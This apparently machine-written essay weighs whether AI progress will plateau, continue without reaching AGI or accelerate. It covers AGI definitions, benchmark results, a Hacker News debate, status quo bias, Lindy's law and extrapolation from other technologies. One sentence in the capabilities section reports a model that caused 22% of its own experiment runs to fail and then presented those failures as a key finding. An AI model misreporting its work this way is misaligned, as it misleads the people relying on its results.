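# Will AI progress stop short of general intelligence? The evidence on continued, limited and accelerating improvement

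## What is being asked, and the possible answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2020s, mainly through large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, solve problems and operate other software. Researchers, companies and commentators disagree about where this will lead. Many expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its common, broad sense means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can. Some expect AGI to be followed by superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Others expect AI to keep improving without reaching either.

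Part of the disagreement is about what the sceptics predict. When a programmer on the forum Hacker News called software jobs safe from AI, another commenter, Tenoke, attributed this to status quo bias (a preference for things as they are). A third person objected that the programmer had predicted continued progress short of AGI, not a halt.

### Four outcomes

People use "plateau" for very different forecasts. Strictly, a plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of capability gains to near zero, so that the models of 2030 would do roughly what the models of 2026 do. Most well-known sceptics of superintelligence do not expect this. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", gained some readers when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned these readers that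 they might not have understood the thesis.

Gains could also continue for decades without ever amounting to AGI, as the Hacker News programmer expected. In one version, called continued non-transformative improvement, AI gets steadily better but never replaces most human cognitive work or sharply raises the rate of economic growth. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They do not predict that this gap will last. If it did, AI might master mathematics and programming while people kept the work that needs judgement.

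A third possibility is that AGI arrives without setting off runaway self-improvement. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects very rapid progress but calculates that the loop through which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, takes no position on the calculation. He thinks AI will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most respects, with or without an intelligence explosion. If he is right, enough years of ordinary fast progress would produce superintelligence.

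Self-accelerating improvement, or recursive self-improvement, means AI does AI research so well that each advance makes the next come sooner. Smith describes belief in it as widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety specialists, and the scenario *AI 2027* is a well-known account of how it might happen. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), dismiss a rapid move from human-level AI to superintelligence as a dream left over from 1990s science fiction.

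These outcomes need not occur in a fixed order. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without people, and they note that strategically important kinds of AI may come before or after AGI. A model that writes excellent training code but cannot remember last week's work might speed up AI research while falling well short of general intelligence, so evidence against AGI is not necessarily evidence against acceleration.

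### How a current model is made

A large language model is a neural network made of layers of simple arithmetic units, with each layer transforming the numbers from the layer below. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes pretraining, the first stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing, each word encoded as a list of numbers, and predicts the missing word. Software then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts and some reasoning, because all of these help it predict the missing word.

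The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This works most easily on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically, such as mathematical proofs or programs with tests. A computer can't check a business strategy this way, which is one plausible reason for the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

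A company can then connect the model to tools and let it work as an agent. The agent opens a file or runs a program, reads the result and chooses the next step, sometimes continuing for hours. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. The company trained it on more than 100,000 graphics processors, in its largest training run up to then, and for the first time gave other models a significant role in supervising the training, Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

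Developers and outside testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why it is easy to read too much into the scores. Designers often calibrate a benchmark against earlier AI rather than people, they tend to pick tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the test.

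### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Showing that a model meets the charter's definition would require evidence from many occupations, but OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026).

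Another problem with the charter's wording is that its threshold can move even if the AI stays the same. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, pointed out in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested paid work more directly by giving six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the output to the standard for employees. The leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because the same work from a human would have been rejected or sent back. *How good are Fable 5.2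 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that neither of these newer models met the employee standard. Eleven tasks at one organisation are too few to settle a question about most of the economy. Still, agents should be able to take over desk research on a computer fairly early, so their failure at it counts against the view that AI has already passed the economic threshold.

Hendrycks and colleagues measure AI against a person rather than the economy. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive breadth and depth of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten abilities, each worth up to ten points, taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results.

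| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

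The total doubled in two years, and the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. GPT-5 could not go on learning from its own experience as a new employee does. A sum hides such a hole, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would suffer from a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers an alternative in which severe weaknesses count for more. It combines the ten scores with an adjustable exponent *p*:

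AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here each *s* is the share of available points in one ability. With *p* = 1, the result is the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5. With *p* = 0.5, it is about 49%, and as *p* approaches zero it falls to zero, because GPT-5 scored zero in one ability. How close GPT-5 was to AGI therefore depends on how much strength in one ability may make up for weakness in another, which cannot be determined by testing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that researchers also do not know whether a test item written for people measures the same property in a machine.

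ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan, and humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which passes on only the notes the model kept, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Human players also remember their earlier reasoning, so the higher figure is arguably the fairer comparison. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% with the same kind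 of set-up.

ARC Prize did not conclude that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark covers fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of general intelligence. Even so, by the end of 2026 GPT-6 Astra and its successor had nearly reached the maximum score on a leading test of learning efficiency, but had failed an ordinary test of office work.

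### The argument that AGI has arrived

The most serious academic case that AGI already exists is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026). It argues that sceptics hold machines to standards that no individual person meets, since nobody is infallible or competent in every field. It also argues that a mind need not resemble a human one or have a working body to be intelligent, and that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

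Chen and colleagues propose three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is the Turing test, in which a machine must converse adequately. In one such test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models meet both tiers. They do not require the third, superhuman tier, which includes revolutionary scientific discoveries, because most humans could not meet it.

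*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the article, objects that it treats "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. The objection is reasonable, because a system can be flexible and competent across many subjects and still be unable to do nearly all cognitive work. Comparing AI with individual people excuses its errors and gaps in knowledge, but almost every adult can learn a job over some months and retain what they learned, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. By Chen and colleagues' standard, progress has already reached AGI, and only superintelligence and self-acceleration remain in dispute. If AGI means the ability to do nearly all cognitive work, the Epoch results indicate that it had not arrived by November 2026.

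Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, takes a position in between. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether an AI equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answers "almost". He calls its abilities "jagged" because the model performs at expert level in many areas and falls well behind people in others.

### What "transformative" means

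People who reject forecasts of superintelligence can still expect AI to matter a great deal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They contrast their view with one of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In November 2026, they and Bommasani called advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

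Unlike many AI executives, Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI changes society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the benefit depends on whether regulators and researchers can make testing faster.

Forecasters often use "transformative AI" more strictly, to mean systems that change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. This implies a sharp rise in economic growth or the replacement of most human labour. Two people can therefore agree that AI is transformative while one expects an effect like that of electrification and the other expects machines to take over most work within a decade.

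### What present systems can do

The leading models of late 2026 often do expert work from a short instruction. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, and he knew of no public instructions for doing so. The model read the code of the two applications that control the device and wrote six working games at the first attempt. It also planned a business after reading public agendas from 201 city and county governments, but Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business. According to Fried, GPT-6 Astra helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers, and OpenAI rated it able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance.

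Even the best models are stronger in some fields than in others. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics on Epoch AI's indices of benchmark performance but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. The remaining weaknesses are mostly failures of judgement. When Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famous literature course, he found no major factual errors, but the first version was joyless and the second childish, and the model detected neither fault. In Epoch's test, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its own experiment returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study. Kapoor and colleagues had agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

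On 20 November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

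## Is a continuing trend evidence or only a default assumption?

### The exchange on Hacker News

The argument about status quo bias began on 3 April 2025, when Tenoke posted a link to *AI 2027* on Hacker News. The user ahofmann dismissed the scenario as "horse manure". He predicted that AGI would not happen and that language models would remain tools that got "slightly, or quite a bit better" at automating things. Tenoke called this "naive in a status quo bias way" and asked why and where he expected progress to stop.

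ahofmann mentioned only after this that he writes ordinary PHP software for a living. GPT-4 had frightened him when it came out, but he had since found that fixing a model's code often took longer than writing his own, so he considered his job very secure. He thought models might have to become a hundred or even ten thousand times faster, and process far more of a project at once, before they could work out how a new feature should fit into it. He thought that might become affordable in five or eight years, though not in two, and in his opinion it still would not be AGI.

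AnimalMuppet, the third person in the exchange, replied that ahofmann had predicted continued progress without AGI. AnimalMuppet thought the relevant questions were then whether the current path leads to AGI and how far along it AI has come, and saw no "status quo bias" answer to either.

This is a fair reading of ahofmann's first comment, but "slightly, or quite a bit better" is so vague that almost any result short of AGI would fit it. Another user, kubb, predicted more specifically that in 2027 AI would still be unable to write a compelling novel, operate heavy machinery, teach, or build a software system that solves a real problem. The software prediction had failed by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 could write working programs for an unfamiliar device from a short instruction.

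The thread's best argument for the sceptics was PollardsRho's comparison of AI with cars. Cars are much more efficient than they were 50 years ago, but nobody concludes they will soon need no fuel or recharging. Air resistance still limits them, and adding more researchers won't produce a perfectly efficient engine. PollardsRho thought AI was in a similar position because each gain in quality seemed to require exponentially more computing resources. PollardsRho also thought future improvements would probably be no bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

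### Does status quo bias apply to forecasts?

Psychologists and economists use "status quo bias" to mean people's tendency to stick with an existing option. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions. In one, the student had inherited money and had to choose an investment. Some students read that the inheritance was in cash. Others read that much of it was already in shares of a particular company, and that switching would cost next to nothing. Both groups chose from the same options.

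Most options attracted more students when they were presented as the existing arrangement. Pooling the answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option's share as the status quo was 0.17 plus 0.83 times its share under neutral wording, so an option that half the students would pick under neutral wording would get about 59% as the status quo. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the scenarios with two samples of just over 300 Americans each and found strong support for the effect in three of them.

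Predicting is different from choosing. In the investment question, already holding the shares was no reason to think them a better investment, but AI's present ability is evidence about its ability next year. Several of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's explanations also fit forecasts poorly. People weigh losses more heavily than gains and regret a bad result more if their own action caused it, but someone who predicts that AI will improve neither gives anything up nor changes anything.

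Anchoring, another of their explanations, applies more easily here. People who anchor start from a given number and adjust it too little. When students had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers, they gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if they had read that it previously received 100,000, and 200,000 if they had read that it previously received 300,000. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that anchoring might also affect probabilistic forecasts, but did not test this. They extend their idea to scientists' beliefs only through historical examples, such as the 17 observers who saw Uranus and dismissed it before anyone recognised it as a planet.

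A programmer who starts from GPT-4's mistakes and imagines a somewhat better GPT-4 could well be anchoring in this way. So could an enthusiast who has watched AI improve every year since 2019 and is used to rapid improvement. To prove that either of them has adjusted too little, we would need to know roughly where AI is going, which is the matter in dispute. Even a proven bias would only explain why someone made a forecast, and the forecast might still be right.

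### Exponential growth bias

Tenoke could have made a stronger charge by citing exponential growth bias, which does concern estimates. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, define it as a tendency to partly neglect compounding, and classify about a third of a representative US sample as fully biased. In an early experiment that Teichman and Zamir (2022) describe, 90% of participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth.

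Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, set out a formula for the bias that Wagenaar and Sagaria had proposed in 1975. If a quantity starts at *x* and grows at a rate *g*, its true value after *t* years is *x*(1 + *g*)ᵗ. A biased person expects

α*x*(1 + *g*)^(β*t*)

where α is at least 1 and β is at most 1. Someone whose α and β both equal 1 makes no error. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that β was typically below 0.2 in earlier experiments, with α at or slightly above 1. Suppose that some measure of AI doubles every year. After seven years it will have grown 128-fold, but a person with α = 1 and β = 0.2 will expect it to have grown only about 2.6-fold.

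People make this error even about events they have just lived through. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, a study of the early Covid-19 pandemic, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

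The researchers in these studies either knew that the true series was exponential or had the actual counts for comparison, but nobody has next year's figures for AI. Schonger and Sele themselves note that most or all exponential growth has a capacity limit, so a logistic curve, which flattens towards a ceiling, may be a better model of the long run.

It also matters which quantity is growing. If PollardsRho is right, the quality *Q* of a model rises with the logarithm of the resources *C* used to build it, so *Q* = *a* + *b* log *C*. If those resources grow exponentially, as *C* = *C*₀e^(*kt*), then *Q* = *a* + *b* log *C*₀ + *bkt*. Someone who expected linear gains in quality over time would then be correct, even though resources were growing exponentially.

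### A constant level and a constant rate

People in this debate start from different default forecasts. Some assume that AI's level of ability will stay roughly constant, while others assume that it will keep improving at roughly the same rate. Calling a forecast biased implies that there is one neutral forecast to compare it with, but the two groups don't share one.

If every company stopped training new AI models tomorrow, the existing ones would go on working as well as they do now. But AI keeps improving at the same rate only if people keep buying computers, gathering data and finding better methods, and if those efforts keep succeeding. Anyone who predicts that AI will stay at its current level therefore has to explain why this work will cease or stop succeeding, which is what Tenoke asked ahofmann to do. A prediction of steady improvement also needs an explanation of why the work will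 go on growing as fast as the trend requires.

A constant rate can also mean either a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year. Suppose that the longest task an AI can complete grows from one hour to two in a year. If it keeps gaining an hour a year, it will reach four hours two years later. If it keeps doubling every year, it will reach eight. Both forecasts fit the data up to that point, so choosing between them requires a longer record or knowledge of what drives the gains. A forecast that holds the rate constant also rules out both a plateau and self-acceleration.

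A past trend is evidence about the future to the extent that its causes are still operating. Someone who knows that companies have already ordered the chips for a much larger training run has a good reason to expect the trend to last through that run, and a stronger one than someone who has only seen the curve. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, has made the main attempt to say how much weaker the evidence from the curve alone is.

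### Alexander's argument

Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) argues against the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic.) Alexander accepts that no process grows for ever. An epidemic, for example, spreads exponentially only until it runs short of people to infect. But the slogan can't be used to predict when a trend will level off, and forecasters have often predicted this too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they then kept falling. Alexander finds the same mistake in forecasts of solar power and in a curve that a Wharton team fitted to a measure of AI capability in early 2026.

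Alexander picked these cases to make a point, so they show that early calls can fail, but not how often. His main argument doesn't depend on them. He writes that the best way to predict a bend in a trend is to understand the process behind it, as epidemiologists do when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it. AI forecasters understand some of their process, such as the cost of data centres, but they don't know how long researchers will keep finding ways round data shortages, or why larger models keep getting better.

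Alexander proposes Lindy's law for conditions of "true ignorance". Under this law, a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In his example, a visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago should be astonished to see it erupt within the hour, but if it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely. People usually date the start of the present era of AI, in which companies have improved models largely by scaling them up, to 2019. By Lindy's law, the era would therefore last about seven more years from 2026, and Alexander gives a 22% chance that it will end in less than two.

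### Working the rule

His figure follows from a short formula. Suppose that a trend has lasted *T* years and that the present is a random moment in its whole life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the trend to last at least *t* more years, that fraction must be no greater than *T*/(*T* + *t*), so

chance of at least *t* more years = *T*/(*T* + *t*)

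With *T* = 7, the chance of two more years is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance of an earlier end is Alexander's 22%. The chance of three more years is 70%, of seven more 50%, and of 21 more 25%. The forecast is very vague, with a central 95% range of about nine weeks to 273 years.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises this problem for any use of the law as a predictor, asking how one defines the thing whose age is to count. Alexander himself, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, dates modern deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) from 2010, and the practice of having models reason at length before answering from 2024. Each could serve as the start of "the trend" in AI:

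| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of 3 more years | Chance of 7 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 84% | 70% |
| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 70% | 50% |
| Long reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 40% | 22% |

"On average" is ambiguous too, because Lindy's law can legitimately be read as a claim about either the median or the mean. The formula makes seven years the median. It has no finite mean, because it leaves a small chance that the trend will last an enormously long time. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, uses the mean instead and derives a steeper power law for lifetimes. If the mean remaining life equals the present age *T*, the chance of *t* more years becomes [*T*/(*T* + *t*)]². The chance that the scaling era ends within two years then rises from 22% to 40%, and the chance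 that it lasts seven more years falls from 50% to 25%.

In either version, a trend "ends" when its shape changes in any way. A sharp acceleration in AI progress would end the trend, as would a plateau, so the 22% is not the probability of a plateau alone.

### What the rule assumes

The physicist J. Richard Gott introduced the reasoning behind the formula in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Gott assumed only that he was a random intelligent observer, and calculated with 95% confidence that humanity's total lifespan would be between 0.2 million and 8 million years. He also applied the rule to Broadway plays, the Berlin Wall and much else.

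Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, found a flaw in the derivation. In a large collection of ongoing processes that started at random times, half will be in the first half of their lives, however long those lives are. This is true but useless for prediction, because it describes processes before anyone has checked their ages. A forecaster who knows that a trend is seven years old must ask what share of the trends that reach seven years go on to 14. That share would be zero if every technological trend lasted exactly eight years.

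Caves gives the correct formula for the chance that a trend of age *T* lasts *t* more years. It is *S*(*T* + *t*)/*S*(*T*), where *S*(*x*) is the share of such trends that last at least *x* years. This equals *T*/(*T* + *t*) only if *S*(*x*) is proportional to 1/*x*, meaning that half as many trends reach 20 years as reach 10, and half as many reach 40 as reach 20. Other distributions lead to quite different predictions. A radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in the next hour whether it is a minute or a million years old. In old age, a person's expected remaining life shrinks with each year they survive.

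Alexander's calculation therefore relies on a claim about how long trends like AI's tend to last, and he offers no data for it. He says he does not know what his assumed distribution (a Pareto distribution, which has this 1/*x* form) would mean for AI. Researchers could test the claim by measuring the lifetimes of trends that have already ended, including obscure ones.

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Monton and Kierland defend a weaker conclusion, that in many circumstances an older process is likely to last longer than a younger one. Their article describes two geysers similar to Alexander's, one that has been shooting for minutes and another that has been shooting for years. A visitor who doesn't know the time scale should make predictions that don't depend on the unit of time or the date of the visit. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proved that only one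 starting distribution satisfies this condition, and Monton and Kierland show that this distribution leads to Gott's rule.

They agree with Caves that real information about a process should override Gott's rule. Caves gives an example from baseball. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that they were as likely to win as any other club gave 26%, and they did win in 2005.

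Forecasters know much more about AI than Gott's rule uses, such as how fast spending has grown, how long a chip factory takes to build and how much electricity is available. Elliott Sober, another philosopher, objected to Gott that people without data should go and get some. Monton and Kierland reply that a person may reasonably use the rule in the meantime, but for AI much data already exists. 2026 is also not a random moment in the trend's history. People argue most about a trend once it has become impressive, which tends to happen late, and to that extent the rule overstates how long the trend will last.

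Alexander partly anticipates this objection in Astral Codex Ten, since he offers the rule to readers who distrust detailed models of AI progress. The rule has some force against them, because someone who claims to know nothing about what drives AI can't be confident that progress will stop this year or next. But they also can't be confident that it will last another seven years.

### Can a trend continue without reaching AGI?

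None of this answers AnimalMuppet's question about where progress leads, because it only concerns how long progress will last. Progress can continue indefinitely without reaching a given point. If an engine's designers halve its wasted energy every year, its efficiency goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5% and keeps rising, but it never reaches 100%. Progress can also miss a goal because it happens in areas other than the ones the goal requires. GPT-5, for example, still scored zero for storing new memories. If that score never rose, AI could improve without limit at everything else and still be unable to hold many ordinary jobs.

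The claim that AI will keep improving without becoming AGI is therefore coherent, but the car analogy is a weaker guide to whether it is likely. Physicists know, without relying on any trend, that a moving car must push air out of its way and that this takes energy however good the engine is. Nobody has found a comparable law for language models. People are generally intelligent, so general intelligence is physically possible, unlike a car that runs without an energy source.

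PollardsRho's point about cost is a better candidate for the missing limit, though economic limits can move. Another user in the Tenoke thread, lumenwrites, accepted that rising computing costs could slow AI somewhat, but objected that the cost argument assumed no further progress in algorithms or hardware and no further growth in investment. PollardsRho also guessed that GPT-5 might be only "slightly less unimpressive" than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 came out four months later and more than doubled GPT-4's total on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

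Other sceptics argue that AGI will need a new paradigm, a method as different from large language models as those were from what came before. Alexander answers them in Astral Codex Ten by applying Lindy's law again. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was nine years old in 2026, and modern deep learning was 16. The rule gives a one-in-four chance that something as important as the transformer will arrive within three years, and the same chance of something as important as deep learning within about five. Alexander argues that companies could then scale it up quickly because they already own the computers, whereas most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling.

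The point about computers is persuasive, but the dates are less so because they rest on the same untested distribution and on a list of landmarks compiled in hindsight. A new paradigm as important as the transformer might also lack something that AGI needs.

A sceptic could use Lindy's law just as easily. Neural networks date from the 1950s, so researchers have worked on them for about 70 years without producing AGI. If we treat the absence of AGI as the process, the formula gives a 70/77 chance, or 91%, that it will continue for seven more years. The formula also gives the scaling trend a 50% chance of lasting that long. The two results favour ahofmann's forecast over Alexander's. Most people would reject this argument, and they would be right to say that recent progress matters more than the seven decades as a whole. But they would then be relying on knowledge of how AI works rather than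 on a default assumption.

### What each side would have to show

Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level must either produce a model of AI progress or explain why Lindy's law is the wrong default. This demand is as reasonable for a confident claim that AGI will arrive by 2030 as it is for ahofmann's flat statement that AGI will not happen, because the burden of proof grows with the strength of a claim, whether it predicts AGI or rules it out.

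Someone who predicts a plateau would have to say what will run out, whether money, electricity, data or ideas, and roughly when. They would also need a reason to think nobody will find a substitute, since AI researchers have already found several.

A sceptic who argues that AI will keep improving without reaching AGI would have to name an ability that most cognitive work requires and show that it stays the same while other abilities improve. Long-term memory was a strong candidate in 2025. The sceptic would then have to explain why neither more training nor added software will provide that ability, and commit to a date, as kubb did.

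People who expect the present trend to lead to AGI would have to show that AI's weakest abilities are improving too, and that higher scores translate into work an employer would accept. They also need to say what level would be enough for AGI, because without that threshold, extending the curve can't give a date.

A forecast of self-accelerating improvement requires evidence that AI's contribution to research is causing progress to speed up. Years of steady improvement, however fast, do not provide that evidence.

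## How long growth trends in other technologies lasted

Nobody has measured how long trends like AI's usually last. Two studies come close by testing how well forecasters would have done by assuming that a technology's past rate of improvement would continue.

### Testing extrapolation on many technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered 10 to 39 years of yearly cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, they fitted six forecasting rules to the data up to that point and compared the predictions with what happened later. The rules included a generalised Moore's law, in which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles.

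Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did almost as well because production of most of the technologies grew roughly exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−*at*), as in Moore's law, and cumulative production *x* grows as e^(*gt*), then cost is also proportional to *x*^(−*a*/*g*), which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecast errors are usually similar in direction and size.

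Moore's law and Wright's law make different predictions only when production stops growing at a steady rate, and the database had too few such cases to show which law is then more accurate. The difference could matter a great deal for AI, because if companies stopped increasing their efforts exponentially, Moore's law would imply that improvement continues at the same pace, whereas Wright's law would imply a slowdown.

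Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest value of *y* and added τ times the average of the last *m* yearly changes. The expected squared error of this forecast grows in proportion to

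τ + τ²/*m*

The τ term comes from the accumulating shocks, and the τ²/*m* term comes from estimating the average rate from only *m* changes. With *m* = 5, the typical error in *y* is about three times as large 20 years ahead as five years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 such forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but they were larger than the simplest version of the model predicts because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

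Their forecast for solar panels shows how precise the method is. In 2013 panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. Their model implies a price of about $0.15 in 2030, with a 95% range from roughly two cents to a little over a dollar. It gives about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 will be no lower than in 2013.

They also found that faster-improving technologies are harder to predict. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, compared with about 2% for milk, and varied far more around its trend. Forecasters should probably expect large errors for AI too, since it is improving quickly.

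Both studies measured the cost of a unit rather than what the unit can do. This works well for electricity, because a kilowatt-hour is as useful now as it was in 1980. But the price of a given AI ability could fall for decades without AI gaining the further abilities that most jobs require.

The choice of technologies also makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Most of the remaining 53 are industrial chemicals. Many of their records come from a book published in 1972 and stop around then, so the data would miss any later stall. The results are good evidence that a lasting trend is predictable for a decade or so, but much weaker evidence about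 how often trends last.

### Airspeed records

The official airspeed record rose for 70 years and then stopped.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston | 161 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

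By 1939 piston-engined aircraft were close to their maximum speed. The piston speed record set that year stood for three decades, and in 2017 a modified wartime fighter flew only about 13% faster. Jets had meanwhile raised the overall speed record almost fivefold. If the overall record had kept growing at its average annual percentage rate from 1945 to 1965, it would now be about 160,000 km/h, more than five times the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

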